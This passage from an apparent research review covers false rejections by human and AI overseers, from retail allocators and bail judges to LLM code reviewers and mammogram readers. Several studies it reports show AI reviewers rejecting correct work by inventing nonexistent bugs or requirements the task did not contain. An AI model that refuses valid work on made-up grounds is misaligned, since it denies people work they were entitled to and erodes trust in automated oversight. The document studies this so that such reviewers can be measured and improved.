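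Allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they could not understand than from the simple one. Brown reports that even where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, including 10 allocators, and proposed a mechanism they call overconfident troubleshooting. When a recommendation looked odd, allocators tried to work out why the simple rule had produced it, and often invented a story that justified changing the recommendation. For example, an allocator might see that the rule recommends only eight handbags, remember that it rained two weeks ago, decide that the rain reduced sales, and send twelve. The story could be true, but the allocator has not checked how much rain affects handbag sales. Allocators could not troubleshoot the other model's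 recommendations in this way.

The experiment can't show that this was the only cause. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this also made them more willing to accept it. Some allocators may have had a sounder reason to doubt the simple rule, because it ignored promotions and holidays. A forthcoming sale, like the broken leg of Meehl's professor, is a new fact that can justify overruling a formula. The poorer sales suggest that the changes did harm on average, but some of the overruled recommendations may have been bad. A cleaner test would give all allocators recommendations from the same algorithm and explain how it works to only half the allocators.

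### Explanations that win acceptance

Most experiments find that people resist explanations less than this, and often too little. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious chatbot gave a correct or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

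| What came with the answer | Correct answers rejected (F) | Wrong answers rejected (H) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 21.8% | −0.33 | +0.61 |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 17.2% | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| Sources | 26.6% | 31.8% | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Both | 20.1% | 23.1% | +0.10 | +0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Without help, people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, which makes sensitivity negative. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers seemed more plausible.

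Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers. With explanations, people rejected 110 fewer of every 1,000 correct answers, but accepted 46 more of every 1,000 wrong ones. Leaving out an explanation can therefore cause false rejections. In written comments, 28 participants said they went against the chatbot because it gave no explanation.

Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time. A source lets a reader compare the answer with something outside it. Assistance that supplies evidence without a verdict is based on the same idea.

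Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of those for correct answers did. For example, the answer to the Brazil question was "yes", but the explanation put the country's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, or about half. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those with consistent ones. Reviewers who reject an answer because of such a contradiction are responding to evidence, unlike those who reject a handbag order because of an untested story about rain.

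A reader may also treat an explanation as a sign of competence without studying it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which the mere presence of explanations increased trust. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in AI answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

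Explanations sometimes change very little. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on the features of a case, on similar examples, and on both. None improved any form of reliance compared with advice without an explanation.

### What decides the direction

The effect of an explanation seems to depend mainly on whether the reviewer can check it against the case. Cohen and colleagues offer the best comparison because they tested model-written explanations on both the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles. In each experiment, 20 students saw only the AI's answers and another 20 also saw the explanations.

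On the LSAT questions, explanations cut the share of correct AI answers that students rejected from 37.5% to 10.8%. They also raised the share of wrong AI answers that students replaced with the right one from 27.5% to 47.5%. Students with explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Because the questions and explanations were both in words, students could check for themselves whether a step in the argument followed.

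On the visual puzzles, students with explanations rejected 16% of the correct answers, but they also corrected only 16% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate for any kind of help. The differences between kinds of help were not statistically significant on this task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people struggle to translate a written explanation back into shapes. In their study of 27 students, who saw the AI's answer and then its explanation, the explanation raised confidence but not accuracy.

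The tasks also used different models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking caused the difference, though the other results are consistent with that idea. Kim and colleagues' participants knew little about the subjects and mostly could not test an explanation, so it made them more likely to accept the output. Tapestry's allocators knew their work well and could see exactly how the rule operated, but they had no quick way to test their own objections to it. Explanations may cause the most false rejections when, as here, reviewers feel able to criticise the output but cannot easily find out whether the criticism is right.

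### Labels that name an AI as the author

A label can also be evidence if a reader knows that outputs from that source are less reliable. In most experiments on labels, however, the label is unrelated to accuracy, so any effect it has on how readers judge correct outputs is a mistake.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They tested labels on true and false news headlines, some written by journalists and some by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for a label reading "false". The AI label's effect was similar whether the headlines were true or false, and whether people or ChatGPT had written them. Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's versions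 as slightly more accurate than the journalists'.

The effect is small. In the main comparison, ratings dropped by 0.17 points on the six-point scale, while readers rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. A label would therefore change the verdict mainly on headlines that a reader was unsure about.

The second experiment suggests that the label had an effect because readers assumed "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that an AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label no longer had a significant effect. A more precise label may therefore prevent some false rejections with few drawbacks.

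*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect among 4,034 Americans. In the first experiment, each person saw headlines credited only to an AI or only to human reporters, and the AI credit lowered accuracy ratings by 0.076 points on a four-point scale. (The paper reports this as 7.6 percentage points, but Altay and Gilardi convert it to 1.9.) The drop was about twice as large in a second experiment, where each person saw both kinds of credit. In both experiments, ratings fell about equally for true and false headlines, so the AI label made readers more suspicious but no better at spotting false news.

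Labels matter more when quality is a matter of taste. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. The researchers asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched the intended style.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
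|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Part of the effect on people may come from Queneau's fame, since the label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found a similar bias in the models, but they did not repeat it with people.

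Most of these choices have no correct answer, so they can't count as false rejections. The exception is an exercise that bans the letter "e". Queneau's version, in English translation, obeys the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. People mostly chose the version that obeyed the rule, whichever label it carried. Only 12 of 31 chose GPT-4's version when it was correctly labelled, and 6 of 33 when it was credited to Queneau. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a label has less power over people when they can check the work. (Labels do not always push people towards rejection either: the Greek teachers stayed closer to a harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI.)

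The models did not follow the rule in the same way. They chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs when it was correctly labeled and 64% when it was credited to Queneau. GPT-4o Mini praised the passage for leaving out the letter "e".

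## Automated overseers that reject correct work

Organisations increasingly have one AI model review another's work, because people cannot keep up with the volume. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite figures from programming. In their first month with the coding agent Cursor, 806 open-source projects added nearly four times as much code as before, but the increase faded after two months. In teams that used AI heavily, people spent 91% more time reviewing each proposed change. In the paper's own tests, a model typically reviewed a change in a minute or less and cost 12 cents or less on average. A model reviewer saves less labour if it sends a lot of good work back to people.

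The model that did the work often attaches a procedural trace, its own account of the steps it took and checked. Chen and colleagues tested how these traces affect five models acting as overseers and found that longer traces made some of them reject more correct work. This differs from the common worry that a convincing trace will lead an overseer to accept incorrect work.

### More claimed checking, more rejections

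The test used 19 restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer sees four candidates, seven excerpts from real customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The correct recommendation is Le Sel, and the wrong one is Chateau West, which is too expensive.

Chen and colleagues varied the trace while keeping the recommendation and the reviews the same. One version had no trace, another had a four-step summary, and a third had a seven-step account stating that the restaurant met each requirement. The longest version added a claim to have re-examined the requirement that the wrong restaurant did not meet. The reviews appeared with or without the name of the restaurant they described. Each overseer judged every version three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

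The same template produced the traces for correct and wrong recommendations, so a trace gave no evidence of whether its recommendation was correct. An ideal overseer would have ignored this surface feature.

Overseers rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations without a trace and 100% with the longest one, so the traces did not hide errors. In 98% of these rejections, they named the requirement that the restaurant broke. But when the reviews had no restaurant names, false rejections rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with the longest. Sensitivity hardly changed, so the overseers could still tell correct recommendations from wrong ones about as well as before, but were more inclined to reject. The three models below account for most of the rise.

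| Overseer | No names, no trace | No names, longest trace | Names, no trace | Names, longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B (Alibaba) | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Without names, Opus 4.6's false-rejection rate rose from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7's rose from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically significant.

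Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the amount of checking claimed in a trace, since each claim gives the overseer something else to doubt. Length alone explains the rise poorly, because most of it came between the four-step and seven-step traces, and Qwen rejected slightly more correct work with the seven-step trace (98%) than with the longest (96%). However, the traces with more claimed checking were also longer, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of claimed checking from that of length.

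### What the restaurant names fixed

Adding names to the reviews multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 0.34. That would cut a 50% chance of false rejection to about 25%. Across all traces and models, the published counts give a false-rejection rate of about 52% without names and 30% with them.

Names helped because they supplied missing evidence. Without them, an overseer could not connect any of the seven Nashville reviews to any of the four restaurants. The researchers had told overseers to verify claims against the evidence, so it was reasonable to hesitate. (The list of candidates showed each restaurant's price tier, which probably explains how overseers could still catch Chateau West.)

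Two models, one of which was also an overseer in the test, sorted the 934 stated reasons for false rejections. On a sample, their sorting agreed well with that of two people. Without restaurant names, about 60% of the reasons were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. That reason disappeared when names were included. About half of the remaining false rejections treated a lack of proof as an error. For example, an overseer might reject a restaurant because no review confirmed that the service was good. Most of the others cited a piece of negative evidence.

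Some overseers seem to have replaced one objection with another. The complaint about untraceable reviews accounted for roughly 355 false rejections, but adding names reduced the total by only 250, and "not proven" rejections rose from about 60 to about 170. Perhaps overseers noticed the gaps in the evidence only once they knew which restaurant each review described. Or they may have been inclined to reject anyway and given whatever reason was available, so their stated reasons may not be what caused the rejections.

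Qwen's average reported confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so it was almost no use for spotting mistakes. Gemma's average was 75.6 for false rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances, so a manager could usefully send its less confident rejections to a person.

These results come from one narrow kind of task in which the evidence of each error was always in view, so they do not show whether a polished trace would hide a subtler mistake. Both of the steadier overseers came from one company, and five models are too few to determine why those two were steadier. No people did the task, so it is unclear whether human reviewers would react to the traces the same way.

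### Rejecting correct code

Models also reject correct work when there is no trace. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one. The models read a task and a program, without running it, and decided whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third added a request for a corrected program if the answer was no.

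The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

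Every model rejected more correct programs with the fullest prompt than with the simplest. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because the paper gives two different figures, 36% and 46%, for Claude with the fullest prompt on another set of tasks.

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, the fullest prompt prevented about 19 false acceptances and added 267 false rejections. On HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks, its sensitivity fell from 2.55 to 2.13 (with the log-linear correction) and its criterion moved from −0.65 to −1.68, so the change was mostly a stronger bias toward rejection.

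Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations for rejecting correct code. Four kinds made up 87% of them:

| Reason given | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Said the method was wrong, often without an input that would make it fail |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | Faulted the code for breaking a rule that the task did not contain |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | Said the code was off by one, or failed at the edge of a range |
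| Misread requirement | 11.7% | Misunderstood what the task asked for |

The models mostly reported bugs that did not exist and rarely complained about style or speed. Sometimes their own explanations showed that there was no bug. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually answered "no" and then described the code as correct.

Developers meet similar objections in real projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined developers' replies to AI review comments. In 63 discussions, developers dismissed a comment as factually wrong or a false positive, and in 112 they defended the code as intentional. Developers are not neutral judges of their own code, but they often know about constraints that a reviewer cannot see.

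### Reasoning before the verdict

The order of the answer partly explains why asking for an explanation could make a reviewer worse. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model had already committed itself by the time it worked through the code. The fullest prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was "no", which may have suggested that the code contained an error.

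*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether it matters if a model gives its verdict before or after its reason. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, with one design in each pair that passed its simulation tests and one that failed. The models normally gave the verdict first, and in that order OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs. When told to trace the logic step by step after giving its verdict, it rejected 61.4%. Putting the reason first reduced the rate to 33.3%, and combining that order with step-by-step tracing reduced it to 19.3%.

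GPT-4.1 also missed more bugs with both changes, 8.8% instead of 1.8%. But Gemma 4 31B's false-rejection rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8%, and it missed 3.5% of bugs either way.

With the normal prompt, the models that wrote more rejected far fewer correct designs. Seven of the twelve typically produced several hundred tokens (word fragments) per review, including any hidden reasoning, and rejected between 2% and 16% of the correct designs. The five that typically used fewer than 100 tokens rejected between 29% and 59%. The models differed in other ways too, but this pattern fits the results of the prompt experiment. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest rate, rejecting 2 of the 114 correct designs, which shows that false-rejection rates in automated review can be low.

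Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models, but this made none of them more accurate. The five answers were identical for about 93% of the designs, which suggests that most mistakes were systematic.

### Overseers that lean the other way

Mahmud's twelve models together made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. Shen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes to Django, a web framework. The models rejected 6% to 20% of correct changes and accepted 45% to 78% of wrong ones, depending on the model and how much effort the researchers told it to use.

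The errors in that study were harder to find because every wrong change had already passed the project's usual tests. Reviewers also had instructions to reject a change only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. By contrast, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that code-review agents designed to find every hidden issue can raise many spurious ones.

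Results from other subjects also differ on which error is more common. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that, among the best three, 60% to 65% of errors were false acceptances. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model that graded legal answers failed 15% of those that people considered correct and passed only 3% of the rest. Some of the answers it failed were accurate but lacked detail. An organisation therefore cannot assume that an automated overseer is too strict or too lenient without measuring both errors on its own work.

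### When the author acts on the rejection

Rejected work often goes back to the model that produced it. Tanveer (2026) studied this process in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the criticism and had one chance to revise.

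Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B each reviewed the same 100 solutions. Llama could solve almost none of the problems.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
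| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Flash-Lite caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of its own correct answers. By the usual formulas, its sensitivity as a reviewer was 1.45, compared with 2.23 for gpt-oss-20b, and it had a much stronger bias toward rejecting answers.

Of the 18 correct answers that Flash-Lite rejected, it changed only three, and all three revisions were wrong. In one, the reviewer cited a theorem that did not apply to argue that a count of 17 circles must be too high, and the revised answer was 7. Flash-Lite kept the other 15 answers despite the criticism.

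The small number of spoiled answers is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable, because a model that deferred to it more often could have spoiled many more. If Flash-Lite had changed all 18 wrongly rejected answers to wrong ones and still fixed the same nine errors, its score would have been 43, lower than with no review.

The advantage of gpt-oss-20b is less certain than it appears in the table. A usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which may have hidden some correct rejections as well as some false ones. The difference between its final score and self-review's was not statistically significant. All three reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so steps they could not see may have caused some rejections.

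### Were the rejected outputs really correct?

In some apparent false rejections, the overseer has caught a real error that the answer key missed. In an example from *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered a fact in a set of source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models answered questions using the altered passages, and the same three then checked the answers against the original passages.

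The overseers had to flag any factual error, but the answer key recorded only whether an answer had repeated the planted falsehood. Flagging an answer that had avoided the falsehood therefore counted as a false alarm. A human reviewer examined 25 of these cases and found no clear false alarms. In 22, the overseer had found a real error other than the planted one. One answer, for example, had linked an accounting rule to the US financial regulator, although the source credited a different body. The key was wrong in two more cases, and the last was unclear.

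This does not show that genuine false alarms are rare in general. Even if the 25 cases had been a random sample, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 12%. But Selvam and Ghosh chose them to cover different kinds of answer, and only one person judged them. The key was also unusually narrow.

The objection does apply to parts of the other studies. The one hardware design that all twelve models rejected conflicted with its specification, so the models had read the specification correctly. Most of the 27 false rejections in the Django study cited behaviour that the project's official fix shared, though models made that assessment and no person checked it. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a task description may allow more than one reasonable reading. Tanveer's answer key covered only the final number, so a reviewer might have rejected a right answer because its reasoning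 had a real gap.

A study can reduce the problem by asking the overseer the same question that the answer key covers. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models could spot citations of internet standards that newer standards had replaced. The answer key came from the publisher's index. Overseers chose their reasons from a fixed list, and the researchers counted a catch only if the overseer said that the document had been replaced. For correct answers, the researchers counted mistaken claims about whether a document was in force separately from other complaints.

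Shah and colleagues also matched each wrong answer with correct ones that looked similar. One correct answer cited the same document as the wrong answer, but the question was about a date before the document's replacement existed. A model that rejects every answer citing an old document would catch the wrong answer but also reject this correct one. In a pilot, one model did almost exactly that, and it would have looked like a good overseer if judged only by its detection rate.

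If the answer key is doubtful, researchers can recheck it using rules they write beforehand. The recheck has to include outputs that the overseer accepted. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels, relabeling eight changes from "wrong" to "correct" and three from "correct" to "wrong".

In the restaurant test with names, nearly half of the false rejections cited real negative evidence, so some of the "correct" restaurants may have been debatable choices. That could inflate the false-rejection rate at every level of trace, but it is less likely to explain why the rate rose with longer traces, because the restaurants and reviews stayed the same while only the trace changed. A longer trace might have drawn attention to real weaknesses, but for MiniMax and Qwen, rejections as "not proven" also became more common as the trace grew.

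## What false rejections cost

An answer key can show whether a rejected output was correct, but not how much harm the rejection did. Field studies come closer to measuring that harm because they compare the results of overruling a system with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They usually measure the net effect of all overrides, good and bad. If the net effect is harmful, the false rejections must have done at least that much harm, because any good overrides offset part of it.

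### Job applicants, defendants and car parts

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. Workers who left had stayed a median of 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by just over 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

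The researchers counted an exception each time a recruiter hired an applicant over a better-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

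Among the 445 recruiters, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed for about 6% less time, even when the researchers compared recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants. Exceptions did not noticeably raise output per hour in the firms that measured it, so there was little sign that recruiters were accepting shorter stays in return for better workers.

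Nobody knows how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues studied a partial substitute, applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and the firm hired later. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. These late hires may differ from other rejected applicants, since they were still available and still wanted the job.

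The data also did not record job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined would seem to have made an exception. The main result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

Bail decisions have a similar gap in the evidence, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) fills it with a stronger method. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

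Some judges may override the algorithm only because they are stricter or more lenient, not because they disagree about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they looked at what would happen if the court released the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

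That comparison requires knowing how some of the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without any assumption about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers narrowed this range by using the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random. If one judge releases almost everybody below a certain risk score, researchers can use that judge's cases to learn how such defendants generally behave, including the kind whom stricter judges detain. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers estimated this behavior by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

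They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used facts it lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

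A court might want to let only the better judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many such judges there were, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably.

An experiment can avoid much of this difficulty by letting a system's decisions stand in some cases and allowing overrides in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports one such experiment at a car-parts retailer. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. This makes sense if the tool relied on past sales, because a new product has little sales history and a merchant may know why customers want it.

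A later experiment, reported in Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, had the opposite overall result. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm, and their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. Growing products probably do not explain this gain, since they made up only 521 of the 17,476 products. It may matter more that the merchants in this experiment contributed their knowledge of demand while the algorithm still worked out how much to stock.

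Overrides can also help without drawing on special knowledge. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found that forecasters usually improved an algorithm's forecasts when they lowered them, especially when they made large cuts. But it found only weak evidence that the forecasters used relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

### Cancers that readers dismissed

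Breast screening is one of the few settings where a rejected AI output can later prove correct, because a cancer that mammogram readers dismiss will often become apparent later.

In British screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and arbitration settles disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women, with 39 months of follow-up. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, decided the cases that needed arbitration.

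The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged for further tests. In 13 of these cases, the original readers had found the cancer at the same screening. Another 28 cancers caused symptoms before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening, about three years later.

Not all 93 are clear false rejections. The AI also marked where it saw a problem, and experts had recorded the cancer's true location for 84 of the women. In 36 cases, the AI marked the wrong place. Recalling those women might still have led doctors to the cancer, but the readers had good reason to find the evidence unconvincing. The clearest false rejections are the 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer. In most of the remaining cases, it marked the cancer and other areas.

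These dismissals removed much of the AI's potential advantage. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that later caused symptoms and 34% of those found at the next screening. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 8%, compared with about 6% each when both original readers were human.

Arbitration also prevented much needless worry and testing. If one flag had been enough to recall a woman, the AI-assisted process would have recalled 11.8% of women without cancer. Arbitration cut this to 3.2%. The published rates imply that arbitration spared about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall and dismissed about 117 cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged, or about 33 women spared for each cancer dismissed. A reader who accepted more of the AI's flags would catch some of those cancers but recall many more healthy women.

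The mammograms were old, so the readers' decisions affected nobody's care. It is also uncertain how many of the later cancers doctors could have confirmed at the time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI working alone flagged about a quarter of such cancers but marked the exact spot in only 53% to 58% of the ones it flagged.

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women, recorded how radiologists responded to AI flags in actual screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% in the AI group had breast cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist group. By these figures, although radiologists recalled a much smaller share of the women flagged only by AI, those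 flags led to about 10 confirmed cancers per 1,000, compared with about 5 per 1,000 for flags from one radiologist.

The 22% describes only the flags that radiologists found convincing, so it doesn't show that they should have recalled many more of the women flagged by the AI. The 95% of flags that they dismissed may contain many cancers or almost none. The investigators planned to look for cancers that appeared between screenings once enough time had passed.

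A smaller experiment suggests that radiologists apply a stricter standard to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and apparently none that another radiologist had, since the published counts include only 13 dismissals of correctly marked cancers in total.

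The same radiologists were also better at correcting the AI's mistakes. The odds that they would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Half the time they did not know whether the first reading came from the AI, so its tendency to mark harmless calcium deposits, which radiologists can often recognise, may explain part of the difference.

### Why an overseer may never find out

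Some rejections prevent anyone from finding out whether they were wrong. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether release would have gone well. If the judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained, a new arrest may soon reveal the mistake. Similarly, a doctor who orders a biopsy against an AI's advice gets a laboratory result, but one who decides against a recommended biopsy may never learn whether the AI was right.

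De Véricourt and Gurkan model this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. A doctor decides whether to order a biopsy for each of many patients, with advice from a machine that is either better or worse than she is. She does not know which, but she starts with some belief about it. She combines her own opinion with the machine's advice, giving the machine more weight the more she trusts it. She learns whether a biopsy was needed only if she orders it, and she then updates her belief by the usual rules of probability. Otherwise, her belief stays the same.

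Even a doctor with no prejudice against machines can then fail to recognise one that is better than she is. Suppose she is right 85% of the time, while a better machine gives the right advice for 90% of patients and a worse one for 80%, whether or not the patients need a biopsy. Each correct answer she observes multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. One mistake therefore cancels out about six correct answers.

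Suppose the machine really is the better kind, and 100 of 1,000 patients need a biopsy. If the doctor trusts the machine and follows its advice, the results are:

| Machine's advice | Biopsy needed? | Patients | Effect of each on the odds, if she learns the truth | Does she learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Yes | 90 | × 1.125 | Yes |
| Biopsy | No | 90 | × 0.5 | Yes |
| No biopsy | No | 810 | × 1.125 | No |
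| No biopsy | Yes | 10 | × 0.5 | No |

The doctor sees 90 correct answers and 90 mistakes, so she loses most of her trust in the machine. She would have good reason to trust it if she could see all 1,000 results, since 900 were correct, but she never checks the 810 patients it correctly advised her to leave alone.

Once her trust is low enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She now orders biopsies for some patients the machine would not have flagged, and the results often show that it was right. The machine's record among the patients she tests is close to its true 90%, so her trust recovers and she follows it again. She then sees too many of its false alarms, and her trust falls again. In the model this cycle repeats forever, and she regularly overrules a machine that is better than she is.

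With these numbers, the cycle continues if no more than about 40% of patients need a biopsy. If more do, correct alarms become common enough for her to settle on trusting the machine. If the machine is the worse kind and more than about 60% of patients need a biopsy, she may make the opposite mistake and come to trust it permanently.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this can happen in their model, but they did not test real doctors. A real doctor might notice how rarely the machine recommends a biopsy, or hear later that an untested patient had become ill. The doctor in the model uses neither kind of information.

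### What false rejections teach a model

False rejections can also affect future outputs if developers use an overseer's verdicts to train a model. In a common form of training, the model attempts many problems and earns a reward for each answer that a checker accepts. The checker may be a person, a simple program or another model.

Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0. The checker rejects correct answers at a rate *f* and accepts wrong ones at a rate *g*. A correct answer then earns 1 − f on average, and a wrong answer earns g. If the model is right in a proportion *q* of its attempts, its average reward is:

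- q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g = g + q(1 − f − g)

Each percentage point of accuracy therefore adds only 1 − f − g points of reward, instead of the full point it would add with a perfect checker. In the terms used for reviewers, f is the false-rejection rate, F, and g is 1 − H, so the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is H − F. For the reviewer in the opening example, the gap is 0.80 − 0.10, or 0.70.

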